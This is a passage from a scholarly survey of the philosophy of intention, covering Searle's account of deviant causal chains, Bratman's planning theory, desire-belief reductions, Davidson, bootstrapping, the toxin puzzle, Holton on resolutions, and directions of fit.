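Searle's shorter formula for prior intentions does not clearly exclude the nephew, since his prior intention did cause him to kill his uncle. The longer formula does better because it requires an intention in action between the plan and the death. The nephew has intentions in action, since he is steering and pressing the pedals, but none of them is an intention to hit anybody. So the chain must contain the right intention in action, not just any intention in action.

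The climber has no intention in action to loosen his grip, so on Searle's view the loosening is not an action. Pacherie points out that he may not have a prior intention either, because he never decided to let go. His case is therefore mainly a problem for theories that rely on beliefs and desires alone. It would test Searle's view if the climber decided to let go in one minute, and horror at this decision made his fingers slip at once. A prior intention would then have caused his grip to loosen, but the longer formula would still exclude the case, because his fingers slipped before he tried to do anything.

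The longer formula leaves two further places where the causal chain can go wrong. One is between the prior intention and the intention in action. Pacherie says a complete answer to the problem needs an account of how the two are connected. Suppose the nephew spends a sleepless night over his plan and gives it up in the morning out of remorse. Lack of sleep has made him so irritable that when his uncle insults him at breakfast, the nephew kills him on the spot. The plan caused the irritability, which led to the intention in action, which led to the death. Every link the longer formula requires is present, but the nephew did not carry out his plan, because he had abandoned it.

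The other weak point is the causal link between the intention in action and the movement. In a case that Pacherie adapts from Searle, a man has electrodes on his scalp that detect the brain activity that accompanies forming an intention in action. When he forms the intention to raise his arm, the electrodes trigger a switch that turns on a magnet in the ceiling, and the magnet pulls up the metal watch on his wrist. His intention in action causes his arm to go up, which is all that Searle's formula requires. Yet Pacherie is reluctant to say that he has carried out his intention, and she reports that Searle is too.

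The equipment alone can't be what makes this case odd. If someone learned to control an artificial arm through electrodes, and could speed it up, slow it down and stop it at will, we would naturally say that she was raising the arm. The man under the magnet has no such control. In Searle's theory, an intention in action sets off a movement and guides it until it is complete, but here the magnet does the guiding. The formula mentions only causing, so it leaves out this guidance.

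Seeing can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a yellow station wagon rolls into a power line, and the shock makes a bystander with closed eyes hallucinate a yellow station wagon in that exact spot. The wagon is there and its presence caused his experience, so both clauses of Searle's formula are true, but he does not see the wagon. If it rolled on, his experience would not follow it. In ordinary seeing, the experience continues to depend on the thing seen, just as ordinary acting involves continuing control of the movement.

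Pacherie tries to describe the right kind of causation by examining more closely what an intention in action presents. She draws on the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod's work on motor representations, which the brain uses to prepare and control movements. They contain information about the force needed, the position of the limbs and the shape of the object to be grasped. Some of this information seems to be separate from the information people use to recognise objects. Pacherie cites a patient with brain damage who could not recognise objects but could reach for them accurately, with her hand already shaped to fit.

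On this view, my intention in action presents my arm as going up through a particular bodily process, not just as going up. The magnet raises the man's arm by a different process, so his intention is unsatisfied. Pacherie considers whether this makes Searle's causal clause redundant. If only an intention in action can set off such a process, there is no need to add that this intention must cause it.

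She then gives a counterexample. At ten o'clock I am about to drink from the glass in front of me when a loud noise startles me, and I forget about drinking. Five minutes later I form a new intention and drink. The glass and I are in the same positions as before, so the process is the one my first intention presented. But I acted only on the second intention, so it matters which particular intention caused the action.

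Pacherie's solution is that an intention includes perceptions, each tied to the occasion on which it occurs. My first intention would be satisfied only if my sight of the glass at ten o'clock guided my hand, but my hand was guided by my sight of the glass at five past. The causal part of causal self-reference therefore comes from presenting the movement as a process, and the self-referential part comes from the perceptions that belong to that process. The intention doesn't need a separate clause about "this intention". The proposal works best for reaching and grasping. It doesn't extend easily to a prior intention to vote next Tuesday, because no present perception could tie that intention to the act.

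Searle does not set out to define the right kind of causation in purely physical terms. In *Intention and action* he says he is not trying to reduce mental states to anything else, and that any analysis has to use concepts that are themselves about such states. His position is consistent, but it means that an outside observer can't use his formulas to determine whether a movement was intentional without already being able to identify intentions in action.

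Kissine deals with deviant chains by separating two requirements, which he calls the descriptive and relational conditions. The descriptive condition is that what happens must fit the description under which the person intended it. The relational condition is that the person's mind must be related to what happens in the right way, through processes that monitor and adjust the action as it unfolds. Suppose I mean to drink a beer but the bottle contains melted butter. I have still done something, though not what I meant to do, because only the relational condition holds. If ropes and pulleys force me through the motions of drinking a beer, only the descriptive condition holds, and the drinking is not my action.

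The causal link that Kissine requires for a prediction of rain is also a relational condition, but it runs from the world to the mind. He concludes that for states about particular things, direction of fit depends on the direction of the causal requirement. If he is right, Searle's two distinctions are one, and the entry "none required" for belief is wrong in many cases. But a satisfied belief is normally just a true one, and Kissine has to say that a belief about a particular thing can be true without being satisfied.

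### Whether we experience the causal connection

When I look at a yellow station wagon, I seem to be aware of the wagon, not of a fact about what is causing my experience. Several philosophers accept that I see the wagon only if it causes my experience, but deny that this requirement is part of what I experience. Pacherie reports that David Armstrong, Tyler Burge and John McDowell all argued that Searle makes the content of visual experience too sophisticated. A baby can see a ball without having the concept of a cause or of an experience.

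Fukui (1999) argues in *Perception, Intentionality and Self-Reference* that Searle fails to distinguish sharply between what an experience represents and its conditions of satisfaction. Much of the dispute is about this distinction. Searle holds that specifying a state's content already specifies its conditions of satisfaction. If so, anything required for a visual experience to be satisfied, including the causal connection, has to appear in its content. Without this principle, an experience could represent only the wagon and still be satisfied only if the wagon caused it.

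Searle replies that his critics confuse how a theorist describes an experience with how the experience presents things. In *Intentionality* he had already said that a visual experience figures in its own conditions of satisfaction without containing a verbal or other representation of itself. In 1991 he added that a person can have a conscious content without being aware of how it determines its conditions of satisfaction. So on his view, the baby can have the experience without having any thoughts about causation.

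Pacherie accepts this distinction but thinks Searle still needs to explain how the causal connection could be part of the content rather than an external condition on it. In her own analysis of intentions in action, causal self-reference follows from their content but is not a separate part of it, which only partly supports Searle's view.

Jafarov is less sympathetic and says that however long he reflected on what he sees, he would never find the causal clause there. Searle's own approach seems to require that the content of an experience be the way things are presented to the person who has it. If so, anything the person can't find by reflecting is not part of the content. Jafarov assigns the causal connection to the attitude instead. When I see a tree, the tree itself is present to my senses. If I stop seeing it and remember it or want it, the content may stay the same, but the tree is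 no longer present in this way, so its presence must have belonged to the seeing rather than to the content.

Recanati (2006), in *Content, mode, and self-reference*, agrees with Searle that the truth conditions of perceptual judgments have a self-referential component, but locates its source in the attitude. He connects this to the "fallacy of misplaced information", roughly the mistake of putting into the content something that belongs elsewhere. Searle regards orders as causally self-referential too. If I order John to wash the dishes and he washes them without having heard me, he has not obeyed, even though I only told him to wash the dishes. The requirement that he do it because I told him to seems to come from the fact that I gave an order.

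Bochner (2023), in *Fixing internalism about perceptual content*, proposes that perceptual content includes even less. When Paul looks at a tree and sees that the thing over there is a red bird, the content of his experience is just the property of being a red bird. The bird is part of the situation in which we assess the experience, which is accurate if that bird has the property.

Placing the causal requirement in the attitude seems better. It preserves the idea that one person can believe what another sees, whereas Searle's formula adds a clause to what is seen that is missing from what is believed. It also explains why the requirement applies whenever anyone sees anything. The mirror and rope examples are unaffected, because the causal connection is a condition of satisfaction either way.

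### One kind of intention or two

Searle's account of action requires two intentions whenever a person carries out a plan. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, thinks one is enough. Suppose a woman on a kerb intends to cross the street when the light turns green. According to Searle, when the light changes, her prior intention starts to generate new intentions directed at the movements of her limbs. According to McDowell, her prior intention becomes an intention in action. She still intends to cross the street, and the only change is that she has started.

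McDowell compares this with continuing to know a fact. I can express what I know at one moment by saying "The light is turning green", but later I have to say "The light turned green a while ago". My knowledge is the same, and I express it differently only because time has passed. Similarly, the woman keeps the same intention, provided that she doesn't forget it or change her mind, nothing prevents her from acting, and she knows the time has come.

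Brian O'Shaughnessy, another philosopher of action, had pointed out that someone halfway across a street still has an intention about the future, to go on to the other side. Searle accepted this and said that part of the prior intention remains, shrinking as the walker advances but still generating intentions in action. McDowell thinks this is needlessly complicated. If the walker has a single intention to cross the street, then obviously less and less of the crossing will lie ahead of her. Someone baking a cake likewise has one intention throughout, though she has to keep track of having beaten the eggs to know that the flour comes next.

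Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, argues that the idea of a separate intention for the present is either superfluous or ambiguous. If the intention before the act and the intention during it have the same content, there is no reason to count them as two. I can say "I intend to raise my arm in ten minutes", and ten minutes later express the same intention by saying "I intend to raise my arm now". The intention then moves me to act because I realise that the time has come. Brozzo adds that we don't invent a special "desire in action" for someone who wants to go to an appointment at three and sets off at the right time.

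Brozzo agrees that there are two intentions if their contents differ, but denies that they are of different kinds. She uses O'Shaughnessy's example of swimming the English Channel. The intention to swim the Channel must last until the swimmer reaches the other side, because without it she would stop and join her friends in the boat. A more specific intention to use the breaststroke also keeps her moving. Both intentions can also help her plan, for instance by ending deliberation. So we can't divide intentions into one kind for planning and another for acting.

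The amount of detail cannot separate the two kinds of intention either. The swimmer may intend to swim the Channel, to swim around an obstacle, and to swim around it using the breaststroke. Each intention is more detailed than the one before, and there is no principled point at which intentions for the present begin. A person can also act on an intention with very little detail. In an example Brozzo takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Wilma sees a baby about to fall from a fourth-floor window and starts running to save him before she has worked out how.

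Brozzo proposes a hierarchy in which all the intentions are of one kind. An intention to do A ranks above an intention to do B if a person can do A by doing B. For example, someone at a party may intend to have a drink, to do that by drinking champagne, and to do that by taking a glass from a passing tray. People can add lower levels before or after they start to act.

Pacherie would say that this misses a difference in the kind of content, which added detail cannot remove. She compares it with looking at mountains. I may come to believe that some are rounded and some are jagged, but I see their shapes far more precisely than those words convey. Similarly, my plan to raise my arm uses a concept that covers many movements, such as raising it quickly or slowly, or lifting the hand or the upper arm first. When I raise it, the movement has a definite speed and path, which my brain has to control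 even though I may have no concepts for them.

Brozzo answers that intentions can set people moving without such contents. Someone who intends to go shopping for groceries may leave the house because of that intention alone, with no particular route or shop in mind. But something must still control her legs as she walks out of the door, and the example doesn't show what that is. Kissine, following the philosopher Joëlle Proust, regards intentions in action as operations by which the brain controls movements, and keeps the word "intention" for prior intentions. Part of the dispute is therefore about which of these states and processes should be called intentions.

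Searle and McDowell also disagree about whether the plan causes the trying. Searle holds that it does. McDowell holds that the plan becomes the trying, and that a state does not cause itself to continue. If McDowell is right, the last two rows of the table describe one state at different times.

McDowell's view handles some of the deviant chains better than Searle's formulas do. The nephew who gives up his plan and then kills his uncle at breakfast acts on a new intention, because the old one has lapsed. The climber who decides to let go in one minute does not think the minute is over when his fingers slip, so his intention has not become an intention in action. But the man under the magnet still intends to raise his arm and knows the time has come. To exclude his case, McDowell would also have to explain why the movement of his arm is not an expression of his intention.

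## Why an intention ends deliberation and a desire does not

Two friends on holiday both want to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, but only one has decided to go. Her intention and her friend's desire have the same direction of fit, because the world has to change to match them. Searle's causal requirement distinguishes them, since only the intention has to bring about the trip to be satisfied. But that requirement concerns what happens on Sunday, and doesn't explain why she is already looking up buses to the airport on Friday while her friend is still wondering whether to stay.

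Subject matter doesn't always distinguish an intention from a desire. Zaibert (2003), in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, points out that people can desire anything, even a beautiful day, but can intend only their own actions, and only those they think possible. This distinguishes an intention from a wish for sunshine, but a person can also desire to do something she could intend to do, such as go to the movies or fly home.

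In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman looks for the difference between intention and desire in what an intention does after someone forms it and before she acts on it. He treats intentions as parts of plans, which people make in outline and fill in later.

### Settling a question

*Intending, Settling, and Relying* (Alonso 2017) sets out the two kinds of commitment that an intention involves in Bratman's view. One is a commitment to act. If the friend's intention lasts until Sunday and nothing interferes, she will normally at least try to fly home. A desire can work as it should without ever leading to an attempt, so Bratman calls desires only "potential influencers" of action and intentions "conduct-controlling".

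The other commitment concerns reasoning. Once the friend has decided to go, she treats whether to go as closed and reasons from the answer. Bratman calls this being settled on a course of action. Even a very strong desire does not have this effect. In one of his examples, he wants most to go to the Tanner library at noon, but he may still be seriously considering taking the afternoon off for a concert. If he intended to go to the library, he would be disposed to stop considering the concert.

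Velleman makes a similar distinction between settling an issue "actually", by tending to cause the outcome, and settling it "notionally", in one's own mind. As Alonso reports, he thinks that merely having a goal does neither. Someone whose goal is to win a research fellowship may work hard on the application without regarding it as settled that she will win. (Philosophers disagree about whether settling a question in one's mind includes believing that one will succeed.)

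Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions in advance instead of waiting to see what they feel like doing. Deliberation takes time, and people often have too little time for it when they need to act. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. The friend's husband can arrange to meet her plane only if she has settled on a flight.

### An evening at the theatre

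Bratman's 1992 paper *Planning and the Stability of Intention* uses the example of choosing between the theatre and a piano concert. Suppose Nina wants to go to both, but they are on the same evening. While deciding, she weighs the two desires against each other, along with the ticket prices and how tired she expects to be. There is nothing wrong with having both desires, even though she knows she can't satisfy both.

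On Tuesday she decides on the theatre. She may still want to hear the pianist, but she no longer weighs that desire when she thinks about how to spend the evening. Her decision also raises the question of how to get there, which makes bus timetables relevant.

Nina's other plans then rule out some of the answers. She has arranged to see an old friend until six, and a neighbour who could give her a lift to the theatre leaves at five. The lift would be free and comfortable, but she doesn't weigh these advantages against seeing her friend. She rules it out because it conflicts with a plan she has already settled. Bratman calls intentions in this role a "filter of admissibility".

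A taxi and a bus both fit Nina's plans, so she weighs speed against cost. If she chooses the bus, that is settled too, and she can work out when to say goodbye to her friend. Her desires still affect what she does, but mostly by helping her choose among the options her plans leave open. Bratman says that intentions provide "framework reasons", which shape what it is rational to decide but are not extra considerations to weigh.

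### Consistency and means

Plans can guide later reasoning in this way only if they fit together. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, distinguishes two kinds of consistency. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if they could all belong to a plan that does not contradict itself. They are strongly consistent if she could carry out the whole plan while all her beliefs were true. For example, suppose someone intends to have dinner in Boston at seven and to be in New York at eight, and believes the journey takes four hours. Her intentions are weakly consistent but not strongly consistent, because she could not carry out both if her belief were true.

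Bratman holds that intentions should be strongly consistent, other things being equal. Desires need not be. A person can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that they can't do both, without being irrational. If they intended to do both, they would be open to criticism.

The other demand is means-end coherence. A person who intends to do something must also intend whatever steps she believes she must now settle on to do it. Suppose Nina intends to go to the theatre and believes that she can get in only if she buys a ticket by noon on Thursday. If noon is approaching and she still intends to go but does not intend to buy a ticket, she has made a mistake in her thinking. Someone who merely wanted to see the play could let the deadline pass without making this mistake.

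The demand for consistency leads Bratman to conclude that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He gets a reward for hitting either target, but he knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both. Trying for both is sensible because it improves his chances of hitting one. Suppose he hits the first target through skill. He seems to have hit it intentionally. If people intend whatever they do intentionally, he must have intended to hit the first target. He was trying just as hard to hit the second, so he must have intended to hit that too. But then his intentions would be inconsistent with his beliefs, even though his strategy was reasonable.

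Bratman concludes that a person can hit a target intentionally without intending to hit it, as long as he intends something suitable, such as trying to hit it. Searle holds the opposing view, that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes another response, on which the player does intend to hit both targets but the demand for consistency can be outweighed. That would weaken the contrast with desire but not remove it, because conflicting intentions would still need a special excuse, whereas conflicting desires need none.

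### When to think again

Donald Davidson compared an intention for the future to an "interim report", a judgement based on what a person knows at the time. If her view of the situation turns out to be wrong, she generally has no reason to act as she intended. Bratman thinks this comparison is misleading because it ignores the drawbacks of reopening a question.

He distinguishes three kinds of new information. If Nina learns that the theatre has closed, she has to reconsider, since she can't rationally intend what she believes is impossible. If she learns that the play is even better than she thought, she normally has no reason to reconsider. The difficult cases are in between, such as when she arrives to find that the tickets cost more than she expected, or learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby.

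Even if reconsidering would lead Nina to prefer the quartet, it might not be worth the trouble, because it takes time and she has already adjusted her other plans to fit the theatre. Calculating whether to reconsider would use up the time people were trying to save, so they usually rely on habits about when to reconsider. Bratman holds that if Nina's habits serve her well in the long run, she can reasonably go to the theatre even though she would reasonably have chosen the quartet if she had started afresh.

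Settling a question means leaving it closed by default. Nina should still reconsider her plan if it is obvious to her that she would do better to change it, even allowing for the trouble of changing it, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgement.

### Searle's three gaps

A person who has settled on an action may still not perform it, even when nothing external prevents it. In *Rationality in Action*, Searle describes three gaps between having reasons and completing an action. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning* illustrates the first with a worker deliberating about a strike. She may have good reasons to vote for it, but she still has to make up her mind. The second gap is between deciding to do something and trying to do it. The worker may decide to vote for the strike and then not raise her hand. The third occurs in actions that take time, such as writing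 a book. A writer who has started a book has to keep trying and could give up at any point.

Searle claims that people do not normally experience any of these stages as causally sufficient for the next. A decision closes the first gap by ending deliberation, but it leaves the other two open. At six o'clock Nina may know it is time to leave for the theatre, have no new information or doubts about her choice, and still stay on the sofa. Or she may go but leave at the interval. This is compatible with the view of Bratman, who says only that an intention normally leads to an attempt.

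Suppose a man intends to air a room and opens the window. He has made up his mind, shown no weakness of will and finished the action, so he has bridged all three of Searle's gaps. Tuomela (2002), in *Rationality in Action*, a review of Searle's book, argues that the man's motives, including his intention, were a sufficient cause of his action on this occasion, provided he was in control of what he was doing. Tuomela adds that there need not be a law by which such motives always produce such actions.

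Tuomela's point seems right, and it limits what Searle can conclude. People may feel that nothing compels them to take the next step even when something causes them to take it. But the gaps still mark three places where people fail in different ways. The undecided worker has settled nothing, the worker whose hand stays on the table has not acted on what she settled, and the writer who gives up has stopped acting on a decision.

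### Strong desires with beliefs

Some philosophers think that an intention is just a desire in the right surroundings. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, offers three conditions that are together enough for a person to intend something:

- she desires it
- she believes that a certain situation will arise and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the thing she desires more likely
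- if she believed the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would cause her to start behaving that way without further practical reasoning

A desire and a belief together move Nina to act with a force equal to the strength of the desire multiplied by how much she thinks the act raises the probability of satisfying it. If her desire to see the play has a strength of 10 on some scale, and she thinks taking the bus raises her chance of seeing it from 0 to 0.9, the force in favour of the bus is 9. She will take the bus only if this force exceeds that of any opposing desires.

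This account easily explains how intentions control conduct. Bratman's library example shows that even his strongest desire may not settle what he will do, but Sinhababu replies that an intention should be compared with a desire and a belief that are ready to produce action. Sinhababu also thinks the account explains why people reason about means. Desires direct attention to their objects and to whatever might bring them about, so someone who wants to get to the library will naturally notice the bus.

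Sinhababu says people's tendency to leave settled questions alone needs no special explanation, since they don't keep reconsidering their beliefs either. He does explain why one plan excludes another, using the example of Mike, who believes at eight in the morning that at noon he will form an intention to go to the library. Mike has no wish to go now, but his belief is enough to stop him from making other plans for noon. Sinhababu thinks ordinary intentions exclude conflicting plans in the same way, because people usually believe they will do what they intend.

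Another defender of the reduction, Michael Ridge, adds a desire not to deliberate further. Sinhababu rejects this addition, pointing out that a person with such a desire would anxiously watch her own mind for signs of deliberation. Most people who have made a decision stop thinking about it.

The reduction has more trouble with ties. Bratman observes that people often settle on one of several options they find equally attractive. If Nina's desires for the play and the concert are equally strong, neither can prevail. Sinhababu can say that one desire grew slightly stronger for a moment. In his example, Tanya changes her mind several times between vodka and tequila on her way to the bar, as small changes in her desires alter her intention and her belief about what she will order. This describes Tanya convincingly, but once Nina has picked the play, she usually stops wavering, even though her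 desires remain evenly balanced. Her belief that she will go can't keep her plan steady, because she believes it only as long as she has the plan. Sinhababu could appeal to new desires, such as not wanting to waste the ticket, but people often stick to an arbitrary choice before they have spent anything on it.

The account does better at explaining why people change their minds without learning anything new. Susie has decided to break up with Robert tonight, and she knows exactly how he will plead with her. When he does, she reconsiders. Sinhababu explains that seeing and hearing Robert strengthens her desire for him in a way that merely knowing about his charms did not. On Bratman's account, she should normally have left the question closed, but that doesn't explain why she reopened it.

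Sinhababu's third condition also requires the desire and belief to cause action "without further practical reasoning", which is close to what Bratman means by being settled. So even if intentions consist of desires and beliefs, most desires do not meet this condition. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, argues that it therefore matters little to someone designing an artificial agent whether intentions reduce to desires and beliefs, because the important point is that intentions and mere desires have different roles.

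### Davidson's all-out judgement

Davidson originally thought that talk of the intention with which someone acts did not refer to a separate state of mind. He later saw that this leaves out people who intend to do something but have taken no steps towards it, such as a reviewer who has not yet opened the book. He then proposed that an intention is an all-out judgement that an action is desirable. A person may judge that smoking a cigarette is desirable because it would be pleasant and undesirable because it would harm her. Each of these judgements is conditional on a particular consideration. If she judges simply that smoking it is desirable, she makes an all-out judgement, which Davidson identified with the intention to smoke it.

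This view explains how an intention can end deliberation, since we seem to deliberate in order to reach an unconditional verdict. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman objected that people can choose between options when they know that neither is better. If the judgement is that the play is better than any alternative, Nina can't reach it when she thinks the concert is equally good. If the judgement is only that the play is no worse than the alternatives, she can judge the same of the concert. She would then intend to go to both, knowing that she can't go to both.

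Eugene Chislenko, a defender of the stronger version, suggests that a person facing a tie can let herself drift until one option stands out. This might work for the donkey in the traditional story who stands between two identical bales of hay, since he will eventually drift slightly closer to one. It is less plausible when the options are too different to count as equally good. Someone torn between careers in law and music may think neither is better, and still think so after the law firm offers a slightly higher salary. Because a small advantage does not settle the matter, she has to settle it herself. Ties of one sort or another are also common. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* reports his view that when people choose without judging one option best, it is most often because they lack the time or resources to find out which is.

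Weakness of will raises a different problem. A smoker concludes that she ought to quit but decides to go on smoking. Davidson answers that her conclusion is still conditional, because she judges only that quitting is better in light of all the considerations she has taken into account. Her all-out judgement is that smoking is better. The two judgements are logically consistent, just as the evidence in a trial can point to a man's guilt although he is innocent.

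Few philosophers have accepted this as a full account of weakness of will. People seem able to judge without qualification that they should quit smoking and still light a cigarette. A person may see that the balance of reasons favours quitting, understand that this makes quitting better, and still not intend to quit. Ties show that people can settle on an option without judging it better than the others, and weakness of will suggests that even when they do make such a judgement, it can fail to settle what they intend.

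### Reasons from nothing

If an intention is not a judgement about what is best, it is hard to see how it can affect what a person ought to do. Suppose the reasons slightly favour the concert, but Nina chooses the theatre on a foolish whim. If her intention gives her a new reason to go to the theatre, the reasons could now favour the theatre, and her foolish choice would become sensible just because she made it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

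Bratman denied in 1987 that intentions are additional reasons for acting. If they were, an intention would be one consideration among many, and the demand for means-end coherence would be too weak. Someone who intends to go to the theatre and needs a ticket can't let other considerations outweigh that need while still intending to go.

Bratman instead defends the habit of sticking to plans by its benefits over time. This resembles rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow rules that have good results when generally followed, and it faces a similar dilemma. If the benefits of the habit give Nina a reason to go to the theatre on this occasion, bootstrapping returns. If they don't, she has good reason to maintain a habit that sometimes makes her act irrationally. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused rule utilitarians of "rule-worship" for keeping a rule even when breaking it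 would clearly do more good. Bratman makes an exception for obvious cases to avoid this charge.

Another reply is that the demand for coherence has wide scope, which means that it forbids a combination of states without saying which one should go. Broome (2002), in *Practical reasoning*, argues that an intention gives no reason to fulfil it or to take the means, although the relation between an intended end and the means a person believes necessary is strict. Bratman later adopted Broome's idea of wide scope. Suppose a nephew intends to murder his uncle and believes that he has to buy poison to do it. He would be incoherent if he kept this intention and did not intend to buy poison. But it does not follow that he should buy poison, because he can also become coherent by giving up the murder.

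This works well for coherence at a single time, but it doesn't explain why anyone should keep an intention from one day to the next, because dropping the intention always satisfies the demand. The reason to keep it must still come from the benefits of stable plans, or from the value of governing one's own life over time, which Bratman emphasises in his later writings. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny are more radical and regard the supposed demands as a myth. In their view, people have reasons for particular actions, and there is no further requirement to be coherent.

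Some philosophers accept that intentions can provide reasons, but only for actions that would have been rational anyway. On this view, Nina's intention gives her no reason to make the foolish choice, but it can count when the play and the concert are tied. The compromise is attractive because a decision seems to make the most difference in a tie, where neither option would be a mistake.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle that tests how much an intention can justify. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but do no lasting harm. If you form the intention, you will have the money by morning, before you need to drink. In the afternoon, drinking will bring you only illness, so if you are rational you will not drink. You can see this at midnight, which makes it hard to form the intention.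 If intentions easily created reasons, there would be no puzzle, because deciding to drink would give you a reason to drink.

Edward McClennen thinks you should form the intention and then drink, since people who follow this policy get the money. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff 2022) quotes a general principle from David Gauthier that supports him. Gauthier holds that it is rational to make a commitment and limit later deliberation to actions compatible with it, provided that you expect your life to go better than if you had made no commitment. A million dollars and an afternoon's illness are better than neither, so by this principle you should drink. But the principle compares drinking with never having made the commitment. For Bratman, the comparison that matters is with pouring the toxin away, since in the afternoon you can do that and still keep the money. His answer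 is more convincing about the afternoon, although someone who could follow McClennen's policy would end up richer.

### Resolutions

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton considers someone who wants to work this evening but knows she will want to do something else more when evening comes. She can protect her present judgement by forming a resolution, which Holton defines as an intention meant partly to defeat contrary inclinations that she expects to have. Someone who drops a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat may be weak-willed, whereas someone who drops an ordinary intention because of a new desire, for example by changing restaurants, is at worst fickle.

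For Holton, weakness of will is therefore different from acting against one's better judgement. If a man is convinced that he should give up meat but cheerfully admits that he has never intended to, he is inconsistent, but Holton would not call him weak-willed. Holton would use that term for a man who repeatedly vows to stop and gives in each time. The change of mind must also be unreasonable. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it is like and becomes desperately thirsty, it would be stubborn to continue. *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* defines weakness of will in this way, but *What in the world is weakness of will?* calls it rash of Holton to claim that this alone is the ordinary notion.

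Resolutions also bear on the view that intentions reduce to desires. A smoker may prefer quitting soon to never quitting and yet, each time she is offered a cigarette, prefer to smoke that one. If she always acts on her strongest desire, she will keep putting off quitting. A defender of the reduction can add that the smoker strongly desires to keep her resolutions, or believes that she will never quit unless she refuses this cigarette. That belief is hard to justify, since many people quit only after several attempts. Holton's main objection is that keeping a resolution takes effort, whereas on these accounts she simply acts on her strongest desire. He infers that people have a separate faculty of willpower, which they use to avoid reconsidering their resolutions.

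He supports this with Walter Mischel's experiments on children. A child could ring a bell at any time to get one cookie, or wait for an adult to return and get two. Children who could see the cookies were much worse at waiting. The successful ones covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Holton thinks that the sight of the cookies made children reconsider. But Sinhababu's explanation of Susie fits these results too, since seeing a cookie may simply strengthen the desire to eat one now. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right.

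Holton distinguishes rehearsing a resolution from reconsidering it. A smoker who has resolved to quit can't just forget about her resolution, because she has to notice when she is reaching for a cigarette. She needs to rehearse it, which means reminding herself of it, and perhaps of her reasons, without suspending it. Holton compares this to inspecting the bolts on a sluice gate without removing them.

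This becomes harder if temptation changes her judgement, so that she sincerely thinks she should have one last cigarette. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) asks how it could then be rational to refuse. Holton answers that a resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider. This is a weaker claim than saying it gives her a reason not to smoke, so it carries less risk of bootstrapping. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* he treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to be deflected from it. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first.

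*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* proposes that she attend instead to her disagreement with her own past judgement. Yesterday, with no cigarettes around, she thought that she should not smoke today, and she can treat this much like disagreement from a sensible friend. Her earlier judgement gives her grounds to doubt her new one, and the mere fact that she made a resolution does not supply those grounds.

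## States that seem to have both directions of fit

A woman who has decided to fly home on Sunday usually expects to be home that night. Her intention guides her actions, and it also seems to provide information about the future that she can use in making other plans. If a single state can have both directions of fit, the two directions don't divide mental states into two separate groups. Philosophers have made similar claims about animal signals and moral judgements.

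### Why a mismatch can't call for two changes

One well-known proposal is Searle's, that declarations such as "You're fired" have a double direction of fit. Laitinen's *Against representations with two directions of fit* gives a general argument against it, using Anscombe's two lists. If "bananas" is on a list but not in the basket, correcting either the detective's list or the shopper's basket produces a match.

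If a shopping list had both directions of fit, a mismatch with the basket would require changing both. When the list included bananas and the basket had none, the shopper would cross bananas off the list and also add some to the basket, so the two would still disagree. The same rule would then require the shopper to reverse both changes, restoring the original mismatch, and the cycle would never end. On Smith's reading, a state with both directions of fit would tend both to disappear and to persist in the presence of a contrary perception. Laitinen argues that these tendencies would cancel out.

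A defender of the double direction could say that a mismatch requires only one of the changes, and that either will do. That stops the alternation, but nothing then determines which side is at fault. Searle replied, in correspondence that Laitinen reports, that a declaration can fail, and that the fault lies sometimes with the words and sometimes with the world. Laitinen answers that this sounds like two representations with the same content, each with one direction of fit.

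Even an infallible state can have a direction of fit. We can imagine a god whose beliefs are never false and still ask what ought to change if, impossibly, one of them were. The answer is the belief. So even if a genuine declaration cannot fail, as some may think, the question about mismatches still applies to it.

Laitinen thinks people find the idea of a double direction of fit attractive because they confuse having a direction of fit with bringing something about. A stone can break a window without having a direction of fit. If I believe it is raining, my belief helps to make it true that somebody in the room believes it is raining, but my belief is only about the rain. So "You're fired" doesn't need two directions of fit to end a job by representing it as over.

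The argument works only if both directions concern the same content. A state with two contents could be at fault when the first is false, while the world is at fault when the second is unfulfilled.

### The bee dance

After finding nectar, honeybees dance in the hive, and other bees fly to the place the dance indicates. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) holds that the dance both describes where the nectar is and directs the bees to go there. She named such representations after a Doctor Dolittle animal that faces both ways.

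Millikan's account relies on the notion of a proper function, which is roughly the effect that explains why a type of thing continues to exist. The effect can be rare. The reflex to blink at approaching objects has survived because it occasionally keeps something out of the eye, even though nothing would usually have hit the eye anyway. A representation is directive if its proper function is to guide whatever uses it into bringing about what it represents. It is descriptive if what it represents has to be the case for the user to do its own job in the normal way. For instance, my belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help me stay dry in the normal way only if there is one there.

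A hen's food call meets both definitions. It exists because it brings chicks to food, and it can do this only when there is food where the hen is calling. It has two different contents, roughly that there is food here and that the chicks are to come and eat. The bees' dance also has two different contents, so Laitinen's argument doesn't apply to either signal. The dance is wrong if there is no nectar at the place it indicates, but if there is nectar and a bee flies elsewhere, the error is in the flight.

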